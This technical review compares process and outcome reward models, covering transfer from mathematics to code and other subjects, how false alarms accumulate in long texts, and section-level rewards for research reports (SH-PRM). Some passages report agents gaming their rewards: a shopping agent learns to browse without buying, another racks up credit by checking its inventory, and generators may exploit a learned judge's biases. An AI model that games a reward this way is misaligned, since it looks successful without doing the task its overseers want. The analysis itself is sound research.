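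On ProcessBench, a Llama model's average $F_1$ rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and 19.2 with 20,000, but a scorer trained on PRM800K reached 56.5 in the Alibaba comparison. Kamoi and colleagues' results look better partly because half of their training steps came from proofs about mathematical word problems. Poor calibration may also account for some of the low $F_1$, which, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold.

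Even on logic and general reasoning, Chi and Wang's scorer had mixed results against a majority vote. With Qwen, the scorer averaged 61.5% and the vote 54.0%. With Llama, the paper reports averages of 59.1% for the scorer and 57.4% for the vote, but the vote's seven listed scores average 60.9%, which would put the vote ahead. At least one figure must be wrong, because the vote's accuracy on one task exceeds the paper's upper limit for any method of choosing an answer.

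### From mathematics to programs and agents

The strongest result for a mathematical scorer outside its subject comes from programming. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one scorer on mathematics and one on code, both from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each scorer then chose among programs by three generators on four sets of programming problems. These are the accuracies for the smallest generator:

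| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority vote of eight | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Best of eight, mathematics scorer | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Best of eight, code scorer | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

Across all three generators, the mathematics scorer did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two.

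Label quality is a more likely explanation than subject matter for why the scorer trained on mathematics did better on code than the one trained on code. The mathematics data combined PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and kept only steps on which several models agreed, whereas a language model had labelled the code. The starting model was also about nine times the size of the ones behind the 14-subject results and already had a good deal of programming ability. Training on mathematics may have taught it to report errors that it could already detect. Comparing it with the same 72-billion-parameter model before this training would help show how much the training added.

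Chen and colleagues also examined what the mathematics scorer rates highly. The mathematics and code solutions chosen by the scorers resembled each other more than unselected ones did (30.95 against 26.75), on a measure based on a model's internal gradients. In their example, passages in which the generator reconsiders its work received higher scores. A tendency to reward such passages could transfer quite well from mathematics to code, but a finished clinical note shouldn't contain them.

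Steps can also be scored without training a scorer. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) describes DM-PRM, a method for scoring agents, which are models that act over many turns. For each step, DM-PRM puts one yes-or-no question to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text: did the step make progress toward completing the task? The steps are actions in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

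The researchers used the answers to train a small Qwen agent. GRPO, a common training method, gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt ended. DM-PRM adds a separate credit for each step:

$$c_t = \frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ made progress, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in eight attempts at the same task. With this credit, success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in familiar rooms, from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on shopping tasks.

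Fan and colleagues had to change the formula for shopping. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high, and the agent learned to browse without buying. The researchers corrected this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. Documents could have the same problem, because a report's recommendations are harder to get right than its background. A generator rewarded for high average step scores could learn to write more background.

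A simple rule that gave credit to any valid action with a new effect did much worse than DM-PRM. After 60 training iterations, the agent trained with the rule succeeded on 11% of household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO and 72% for DM-PRM. Under the rule, the agent had learned to earn credit by looking around and checking its inventory, which did not help it complete the tasks.

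These results don't show transfer in the usual sense, because nobody outside the company knows what Jev was trained on. The last line of each log also showed the model whether the attempt had succeeded, an advantage it wouldn't have with a document. The researchers found that the kind of step explained far more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, but they didn't report how well the method works with the outcome hidden.

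### When reading the reasoning makes a judge worse

Whether checking the process helps or hurts can also depend on the task. *To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) trained versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on different kinds of task and had each version judge its own work. The judge was given only the final answer in one condition and the full reasoning in the other. The first two columns below are for the model before this training, and the last two are for a version trained to use tools over many turns.

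| Task | Answer only | With reasoning | Tool user: answer only | Tool user: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 72.9 | 91.8 | 76.7 | 95.3 |
| Programming | 84.4 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 48.3 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 81.1 |
| Following instructions | 81.6 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 |

In eight of the nine versions, the judge did worse on instruction following when it was given the reasoning. The version trained on all the tasks at once fell from 80.5 to 27.5. The exception was the tool-using version, perhaps because it had been trained to compare intended results with actual ones.

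According to the study, this happens because the reasoning states an intention. A model may write that it will give exactly three bullet points and then give four, and a judge that reads the plan tends to approve the result. Unlike in mathematics, the errors occur in the output rather than the reasoning.

These judges gave one verdict per attempt rather than scoring each step, so the result isn't direct evidence about PRMs. It does suggest that a scorer for a note or report should read the document itself, not the reasoning the generator wrote beforehand. Scoring a finished note line by line is different from the process checking that failed here, because the lines are part of the output. But some instructions apply only to the whole text. For example, a report can exceed an 800-word limit even if no single paragraph does, and separate paragraph scores wouldn't show this.

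### Subject, task and kind of text

People use "transfer" to describe three different changes: in subject (from mathematics to law), in task (from solving a problem to writing a program), and in the kind of text (from a worked solution to a clinical note). The evidence seems contradictory unless we separate them.

| Test | Trained on | Tested on | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, mathematical scorers | Mathematics | 13 other subjects | Subject | Small gains, mostly where there is calculation |
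| *ContextPRM*, single-subject scorers | Mathematics, then one other subject | All 14 subjects | Subject | Gains of 1.2 to 3.6 points in the reported examples |
| Chi and Wang | Logic | Mathematics | Subject | Weak |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Formal logic and proofs | Reasoning in ordinary language | Notation, and often the task | Good on logic-like tasks, mixed on academic questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming | Subject and task | About as good as a scorer trained on code |
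| Fan and colleagues | Unknown | Logs of agents' actions | Not a test of transfer from a known domain | Large gains when used in training |

The 14 subjects differ in subject matter, but the task and the kind of text stay the same. A law question in MMLU-Pro has one correct option, and its solution is a short argument that ends by naming an option, just like a solution in mathematics. A legal brief is also about law, but it is a different kind of text. Using a mathematical scorer on clinical notes would change all three at once, and none of these studies tested that combination.

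None of them used long documents either. VersaPRM's training solutions have about six labelled steps each and a limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly three pages. Chi and Wang's scorer accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The agents' logs run to fifty steps, but each step is a single action with its result, and the score measures whether the step advanced a task, not whether a passage is accurate or well supported.

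Length matters here because the first four tests in the table all scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of good steps, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is then 11% for a sound solution with six steps and 55% for a sound report with forty paragraphs. A scorer could therefore make no more errors per step in a new subject than in the old one and still reject most good reports that long.

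## Longer outputs: step scores compared with one overall score

Lightman and colleagues attribute the success of step labels in mathematics to credit assignment. An ORM trained on a failed solution has to infer where the error is, whereas step labels give the location. By that argument, step labels should help more as texts get longer, because the error could be in more places. Lee and colleagues argue the opposite. A PRM can make a mistake at any step, so a longer text gives it more chances to reject good work. Which argument is right matters a good deal for reports, which can have hundreds of sentences.

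### Four scorers trained alike

Lee and colleagues, mostly at KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, trained four kinds of scorer from the same starting models and on the same pool of solutions.

| Scorer | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | One score | One label per solution |
| Discriminative PRM | A score per step, of which the lowest counts | Step labels up to the first error |
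| Generative ORM | A written check, then one yes or no | Checks whose verdict matched the solution's label |
| Generative PRM | A verdict on each step up to the first bad one, then yes or no | Checks whose step verdicts all matched the labels |

In mathematics, where the training data was PRM800K, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as earlier work would suggest. Both generative scorers did better still, and even in this domain the generative ORM was the best of the four, slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

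The wider test used the 14-subject data behind VersaPRM and solutions from five generators. The table shows accuracy when each scorer picks one of 16 solutions.

| Generator | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
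| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The two discriminative scorers were within a point of each other throughout, so step labels gave no clear advantage. The generative ORM led by two to five points. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive", which is a little harsh, since it came second with two of the five generators. The discriminative PRM did slightly worse with the mean step score than with the minimum for all five generators, the reverse of the result on clinical notes.

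The researchers then tested the scorers trained on these subjects with questions from MedQA and from LEXam, a collection of law exams. Both generative scorers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3 and roughly matched it on solutions by Gemma. The other generators did so badly on these exams that the researchers left them out.

Generative scorers also needed less data. When the researchers trained each scorer on a single subject instead of all fourteen, the discriminative ones lost a lot of accuracy and the generative ones only a little. That would help in a field with few labelled documents. But the generative ORM took about a hundred times as long per solution as the discriminative scorers.

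A scorer that gives one overall score can still examine individual steps. The generative ORM's instructions tell it to verify the solution step by step. In one training example, a shopper watches a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing, and the question is whether she had a duty to act. The check goes through the solution's reasons for dismissing two of the other options, raises the possibility that some jurisdictions impose a duty when helping is safe, and then approves the answer. Unlike the generative PRM, this scorer doesn't have to give a verdict on every step or stop at the first bad one.

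Such a check may not locate an error correctly, because it can reach the right verdict with a wrong explanation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models that choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed explanation 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a small judge model 44%. With only two possible answers, guessing is right half the time. The generative ORM's training has the same weakness, because the researchers kept any check whose single yes-or-no verdict was right.

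### How false alarms add up

The calculation for forty-paragraph reports applies at any length. If a scorer wrongly rejects each good step with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance that it rejects at least one step of a flawless $T$-step text is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^T$$

With $\alpha$ at 2%, that comes to 18% for ten steps and 64% for fifty. To keep the figure at 18% for fifty steps, the developer would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.4%. Moving the threshold could do that, but the scorer would then miss more real errors.

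False alarms do the most harm in a pass-or-fail check. Best-of-N can tolerate more of them because it needs only one good candidate, and out of sixteen flawless candidates with fifty steps each, about six would have no false alarms. They become a problem for best-of-N when good candidates are rare. If only two of the sixteen are sound, the scorer has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting both.

False alarms compound only when the step scores are combined into one overall score. A person who reads the scores line by line would find one false flag on average in a sound text of fifty sentences, and checking one sentence doesn't take long.

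### What the theorems assume

Lee and colleagues put the length argument into theorems. They define a text's true score as the product of the true step probabilities $u_t$. The PRM estimates each of these as $\hat u_t$ and multiplies its estimates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PRM's total error is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\big)$$

The theorem for discriminative PRMs gives a lower bound on the average squared error:

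$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

It rests on three assumptions about the random part of the step errors:

1. Their average variance is at least $\sigma^2$.
2. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$.
3. $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2k\rho$, so neighbouring errors can't cancel each other out completely.

Under these conditions, the squared error grows at least in proportion to length. A generative PRM's written checks vary between runs, which adds $\tau^2$ to the variance of each step and raises this lower bound.

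Suppose each step score is typically off by a factor of about 1.35, or 0.3 in logarithms, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The error in the sum of the log scores is then typically 0.95 for ten steps and 2.1 for fifty. One bad step that scores 0.10 instead of 0.97 lowers the sum by 2.3 at either length. A text with one such step would therefore rank above a sound text about 4% of the time at ten steps and 22% at fifty. The geometric mean wouldn't help when the texts are equally long, because it divides both the errors and the penalty for the bad step by the number of steps.

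For ORMs, the theorem gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on length:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] \le \tau_{\text{orm}}^2 + \beta_{\text{orm}}^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the logarithm of the ORM's single score, $\tau_{\text{orm}}^2$ is an upper bound on its random variation, and $\beta_{\text{orm}}^2$ is its average squared bias. This half of the argument is much weaker because it assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. Lee and colleagues assume that the same bound on random variation holds at every length, and their proof does not rule out bias that grows with length. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real ORM scores fifty paragraphs as reliably as five.

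The theorems also don't quite describe the scorers in the tests. The theorems apply to step scores that are multiplied together, whereas the discriminative PRM used the lowest step score. With the minimum, each extra step still adds a chance of a false alarm, but small errors don't accumulate.

### Right answers after wrong steps

A second argument concerns solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench. Lee and colleagues call them "aha" solutions, after the moments when a reasoning model finds and corrects its own mistake. A PRM trained on the assumption that everything after an error is also wrong can't give credit for the correction.

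Both kinds of PRM did particularly badly on these solutions. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.5-billion one made the PRMs worse and the ORMs better. Since every solution in this group counts as correct, a scorer that approved everything would have received a perfect score. To check that the ORMs weren't doing something similar, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' results fell sharply, so the ORMs do take the steps into account.

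But a solution can reach the right answer without correcting its wrong step, like the one that counted "2 days in a day" and still got the right number of masks. As in the Alibaba comparison, a PRM's score drops here when it correctly rejects such a solution. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) treats approval of such solutions as a fault in reward models. It sorted solutions by whether the reasoning and the answer were right, and found that existing methods rewarded right answers from wrong reasoning about as highly as fully correct solutions. Solutions with sound reasoning but a wrong final answer earned hardly more than those that got both wrong.

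The ORMs' success is also odd because, in the mathematics experiments, the researchers labelled a solution good for the ORMs only if every step was right. An ORM that had learned this rule perfectly would have rejected the "aha" solutions too. Bad steps and wrong answers usually occur together in the training data, so the ORMs may have learned to rely on the answer.

### Longer solutions, noisy labels and missing examples

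To test the effect of length, Lee and colleagues sorted the solutions from the 14 subjects into eight groups by number of steps, from 1–2 up to 14–162. They measured how well each scorer separated right answers from wrong ones at a threshold of 0.5. As the number of steps rose, both PRMs fell well behind the ORMs.

The evidence from choosing among solutions is weaker. For each scorer, the researchers correlated the average solution length in each subject with the scorer's gain over a majority vote in that subject.

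| Scorer | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.32 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative ORM | 0.40 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With fourteen subjects, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be statistically significant, and only the generative PRM's correlation is. The discriminative PRM's correlation is close to zero. This fits the earlier point that false alarms harm a pass-or-fail check more than they harm best-of-N.

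The generative PRM may instead have suffered because of how the researchers chose its training examples. An existing reasoning model wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded those that disagreed with the labels. An ORM check needed only one verdict to agree, while a PRM check needed every step verdict up to the first error to agree. If the model agrees with the label 95% of the time at each step, 77% of the checks on error-free five-step solutions survive, but only 36% of those on error-free twenty-step solutions. The filter therefore removes more of the long examples. Overall, 51% of the ORM's checks and 28% of the PRM's survived. In engineering, where the problem was worst, the figures were 37% and 13.5%.

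The researchers measured the resulting mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from the training solutions to match the lengths in the test set. It was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the ORM's examples and 3.1 for the PRM's (12.7 in engineering). The generative PRM tended to gain less in subjects with a larger mismatch (a correlation of −0.63). Those subjects also tend to have long solutions, so this result can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of length.

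The researchers tried to repair the filter by no longer requiring every step verdict to agree. With this change, 45% of the checks passed and the mismatch fell by a third, to 2.0. But accuracy with Llama-3.1 8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, far below the generative ORM's 70.0%. Either the remaining mismatch still matters a great deal or the filter isn't the main cause.

Noisy labels are another possible cause, since the language model that labelled the steps in the 14 subjects made many mistakes. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM was very sensitive to this noise, and the generative one was less so. In the 14 subjects, however, having Gemini 2.0 Flash revise the labels raised the discriminative PRM's accuracy only from 65.6% to 66.6%. The new labels surely contained errors too, and a labelling model's errors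 are probably not random. If it applies a legal rule incorrectly, it will mislabel every step that uses the rule, and the scorer can learn the same error.

### Which of these problems documents share

Recovery from errors mostly happens in worked solutions, since a false dose in a clinical note stays false whatever comes later. An outcome reward model (ORM) that doesn't penalize early errors when the ending is right would therefore have no advantage in scoring notes, and might do harm.

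Evaluating documents also doesn't require assuming that one error spoils everything after it. Dropping that assumption, as in the Mayo Clinic training data, gives a PRM more to learn from. If the only mistake in a fifty-sentence note is in sentence five, the practice in mathematics would be to use the first five labels and discard the other forty-five. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM on whole-solution labels instead of step labels, assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. That assumption wouldn't suit labels based on physicians' preferences, since a physician may well prefer a note with one small error to a vague note with none.

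False alarms do carry over, because they depend only on the number of steps and the scorer's error rate. The figure of 64% for fifty steps assumes that the errors are independent. If they instead tend to cluster in a few notes, such as those with an unfamiliar layout, fewer notes will have false flags, but each of those will have more.

Even without aggregation, flags are less reliable when errors are rare, as with the verifier for clinical rationales. If a fifty-sentence note contains one false sentence, a scorer that catches 70% of false sentences and wrongly flags 2% of true ones raises, on average, 0.7 correct flags and about one wrong one, so only about 40% of its flags are right. With five false sentences, about 80% would be right.

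The filter would seriously hinder training a generative PRM on documents. At 95% agreement per step, only 8% of the checks on sound fifty-sentence notes would pass. But since each sentence has its own label, a developer could keep the verdicts that agree with their labels and discard only the others.

### Scoring the work of reasoning models

Long texts also tend to differ from short ones. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used the seven-billion-parameter version of the Alibaba PRM to guide seven generators. At each step, the generator wrote five continuations, and the one with the highest score was added to the solution. Three of the generators were reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with guidance.

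| Generator | Reasoning model? | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Yes | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | Yes | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | No | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | No | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath 7B | No | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
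| DeepSeekMath 7B | No | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

With guidance, all twelve results for the ordinary models improved, and eight of the nine for the reasoning models got worse. The ninth rose from 24% to 41.5%, the largest gain in the table, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that guidance never helps reasoning models. The 41.5% is suspicious, though, because four unguided attempts at each problem produced a right answer only 32% of the time. Most of the eight declines are small enough that each could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

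One of the paper's examples, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, suggests why such texts are hard to score. NuminaMath groups the numbers into fifty pairs that each make −1, gets −50, and then wrongly adds 100, which is a clear error for a PRM to find. Qwen3 also gets −50, but its output continues with doubts about the answer, tests of the method on shorter versions of the sum, and discussion of other approaches. Much of this added text is neither correct nor incorrect, and a PRM trained on tidy solutions has had few examples of it.

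To look for an explanation inside the PRM, Dontsov and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict its score from its internal activity at each of its 28 layers, the successive stages of processing. For ordinary solutions, the predictions became good only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' solutions, the formula already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores at the second layer, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on superficial properties of the text. They then identified 50 internal features that were much more active on reasoning models' output. They interpreted 40 of these as responding to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

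The second finding is limited evidence because the researchers chose features that distinguish one kind of text from the other, and formatting is an obvious difference between the two. They don't report switching the features off to see whether the scores changed. They also tested only one PRM, and the reasoning models' output differs from ordinary solutions in style as well as length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The risk for documents is still plausible, since headings, bullet points and citations are also formatting, and a scorer trained on one hospital's template might respond to the layout of another.

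### One error in texts of different lengths

Studying the effect of length alone requires keeping the error the same and changing the text around it. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a wider test of reward models on long responses, covering answers to questions, answers based on retrieved documents, conversation, writing and mathematics. The better responses average about 3,200 tokens. A scorer has to rank the best of four responses first or, in mathematics, the better of two. Language models chose the preferred responses outside mathematics, so the results there partly measure agreement with those models.

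The best scorers got about 75% right. A discriminative reward model with only three billion parameters reached 74.9%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. In mathematics, most discriminative models scored around 70%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%, presumably because it could work through the solutions in writing.

The general models were much less accurate when they had to mark each response separately instead of seeing all the responses together. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 73.6% to 40.8%. They often gave two responses the same mark, and the test counts a tie as a failure. Such ties are a practical weakness of asking a model for one overall mark. The generative ORM of Lee and colleagues largely avoids them by using the probability of "yes", averaged over ten or more checks, as its score.

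For the test of a single error, Huang and colleagues took 100 of the non-mathematical instructions and proceeded as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to each instruction at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
2. The researchers inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase at a chosen point in one copy of the response.
3. At the same point in another copy, they inserted a similar statement that was true or harmless.
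4. A reward model had to prefer the second copy.

The matching insertion is a good control because any added sentence might disturb the flow. The number of positions grew with length, from one in the shortest responses to eight in the longest. This gave 36 pairs per instruction for each type of error, or 7,200 in all.

The researchers ran two scorers, GPT-4o from August 2024 and a discriminative reward model with eight billion parameters. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It also missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or the end, a pattern that other work on long inputs calls "lost in the middle". The discriminative model was much less affected by length, but it was better at detecting errors near the end.

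Both scorers judge the text as a whole, so these results bear on the assumption behind the ORM theorem. The assumption seems false for GPT-4o, because its accuracy fell with length even though there was only one error to find. It looks more reasonable for the discriminative model. However, these results cover only two models, both old. A current general model would probably read 8,000 tokens more reliably, but a long report with its sources can be many times that length.

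Training on long texts may help too. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 pairs of responses into four groups by length and trained new scorers on each group. The discriminative scorers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, but the generative ones tended to do better after training on longer texts. This is consistent with the suspicion that losing long examples hurt Lee and colleagues' generative PRM.

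Huang and colleagues did not test a PRM, but their results suggest that one might have an advantage. They think their discriminative model focuses on the end of its input because the preference pairs it learned from differ mainly there. A discriminative PRM scores each step right after reading it, so every error is at the end of the text read so far when the PRM scores it. A PRM might therefore catch an error in the middle of a report more easily than an ORM would, provided that it can still find the relevant passage in the source. The 7,200 pairs would be a good way to test this, because each one records where the error is.

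## Research reports: rewarding a document paragraph by paragraph

Developers usually train a generator of long reports by giving each finished report one reward, which credits or blames every paragraph equally. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (November 2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues reward each paragraph separately. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who hid the question from a mathematical scorer.) Their method is called SH-PRM, where SH stands for "short-horizon", because the training horizon ends with the current paragraph.

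### Eight versions of one paragraph

The method works as follows:

1. A training example contains a research question, an outline, the title of one section and the text of all the earlier sections.
2. The generator writes eight versions of that section.
3. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each version from 0 to 5 for adherence (does it stick to the section's title?), coherence (is the logic smooth, and does it follow naturally from the earlier text?) and relevance (does it answer the question?).
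4. The average of the three marks is the version's reward.
5. Training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Each of these "paragraphs" has about 1,480 tokens, or roughly two pages, so "section" is more accurate. The training set has 6,163 of them, based on outlines of three to six chapters in 80 fields.

Training depends on each version's advantage, which is its reward compared with those of the other versions. For version $i$ of section $k$,

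$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the reward, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight versions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a report on heat pumps has a section on running costs, and its eight versions earn 3.0, 3.0, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.35. The two best versions have an advantage of 1.41, the two worst −1.41 and the rest zero.

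With a whole-document reward, every section of a report gets the same advantage. If a report's three sections deserve scores of 4.5, 2.0 and 4.6, its average is 3.7. If the other reports in its group average 3.4, training makes all three sections more likely, including the bad second section.

Comparing versions of the same section also avoids the problem of Fan and colleagues' shopping agent, which learned to browse without buying. Recommendations are scored only against other recommendations, not against background sections, which are easier. Because SH-PRM never combines the section scores into a score for the report, false alarms don't add up as the report gets longer.

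But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. If seven versions earn 4.0 and one earns 4.1, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, almost twice what the best versions got in the heat pump example, where they led by half a point. Fan and colleagues limited this effect by never dividing by less than 0.1. Ties are also a risk because the judge marks each version separately. When Huang and colleagues had general models do this, the models often gave different texts the same mark. If all eight versions tie, the generator learns nothing from them.

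### Marks that don't measure accuracy

Here a step score measures whether a section fits its place in the report, whereas in most of the earlier cases it estimated the probability that a step was correct. None of the judge's three questions covers whether the section is true. The judge receives the question, the earlier text and the new section, but no sources, so a smooth and relevant section with an invented statistic could get full marks. Clinical rubrics have a separate mark for accuracy.

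SH-PRM avoids two of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs because an outline defines the steps and the judge never has to decide whether a step is correct. The third objection, that generators learn to exploit a learned reward, still applies.

### Results on research reports

Xu and colleagues trained three open models and tested them on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. Every model received the same source documents, so the test measured writing rather than searching. The overall score, out of 100, combines completeness, insight, instruction following and readability.

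| Model | Untrained | Best of eight reports | Whole-document reward | Section reward, one mark | Section reward, three marks (SH-PRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 34.80 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 35.92 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 26.85 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM beat the whole-document reward by 2.2 to 3.6 points. Much of that lead came from its three-part rubric, because the whole-document judge gave only one overall mark. With a single mark for each section, Qwen3-32B scored 36.48, only 0.45 points above the whole-document version. Adding the rubric raised its score by another 2.36 points. For the two smaller models, rewarding sections accounted for about half of the gain.

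With Qwen3-8B, writing eight reports and keeping the best scored within a point of SH-PRM without any training. But this approach requires eight times as much writing for every report, whereas training is done only once.

SH-PRM also trained more steadily. The whole-document version collapsed after about 80 steps unless the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model, and with the penalty it soon stopped improving. Each SH-PRM step took longer (52.8 seconds against 45.2), but the 8B model trained with SH-PRM reached its target in 4.4 hours, while the whole-document version was still unstable after 5.6 hours.

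### Local credit and the rubric

Xu and colleagues tested local credit more directly by keeping the section scores and changing only how training used them. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B by rewarding every section of a report with the sum of the report's section scores. This version scored 34.16, compared with 35.61 for SH-PRM, which also led by 1.8 to 3.3 points on each of the four component measures. This is the paper's best evidence that crediting each section for its own quality helps.

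The benefit of section scores is less clear when training adds them up. The summed version beat the whole-document reward overall (34.16 against 33.42), but it did clearly worse on instruction following, and the plain average of its four components was slightly lower (33.6 against 33.8).

The researchers also removed one rubric dimension at a time, using Qwen3-32B:

| Dimensions in the reward | Overall | Completeness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
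|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 38.84 | 36.91 | 33.15 | 45.79 | 41.82 |
| Without relevance | 35.03 | 32.94 | 28.66 | 43.09 | 37.76 |
| Without coherence | 36.04 | 33.78 | 29.86 | 43.77 | 39.29 |
| Without adherence | 36.36 | 34.42 | 30.13 | 44.11 | 39.14 |

Removing coherence lowered insight more than readability, and removing adherence lowered instruction following less than any other score. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that coherence mainly helps readability and adherence mainly helps instruction following.

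It is also odd that every pair of dimensions did worse than one overall mark (36.48), and that adherence and coherence together did worse than no training (35.85). Perhaps the dimensions work well only when all three are used together. But results also vary by chance between training runs, and repeated runs would show how much of these differences is noise.

### How large a segment should be

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the number of segments in a report, but the columns in their results table seem to be in the wrong order. As printed, insight is the highest of the four component measures, at 42 to 43, although it is the lowest in all their other results. The numbers make more sense if the overall score is in the fifth column instead of the first.

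| Segments | Overall score as printed | Probable overall score | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 33.55 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 36.90 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 39.29 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 35.12 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 35.21 | 64.3 |

Six segments did best under either reading of the table, and also on WritingBench, a broader test of writing. But the table is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model, Qwen3-8B, scored 35.61. Under the probable reading, the six-segment version scored 39.29, higher than even the 32B model, yet its WritingBench score was lower than in the main experiment (67.4 against 70.6).

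The proposed explanation for the peak is reasonable: large segments give too little feedback, and small ones make it harder to keep a document coherent. But the location of the cuts may matter more than their number. The training outlines had three to six chapters, so dividing a report into eight or ten segments would presumably split some chapters. Even with six segments, each would be about a thousand tokens long in a typical report from this study, so an editor could use a low score to find the page or two to reread, but not the sentence that is wrong.

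### The same judge in training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the training rewards and also scored the test reports. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects all the methods equally. That seems unlikely, because the untrained model never learned the judge's biases, while SH-PRM learned them in more detail than the whole-document version did.

In one of the paper's examples, two trained models describe how risk spreads between financial institutions. The SH-PRM model gives a numbered list with bold headings, while the whole-document model writes a plain paragraph that includes a real case, Baoshang Bank. The researchers count the list as an advantage. Some readers would agree, but a judge biased toward lists would also prefer it.

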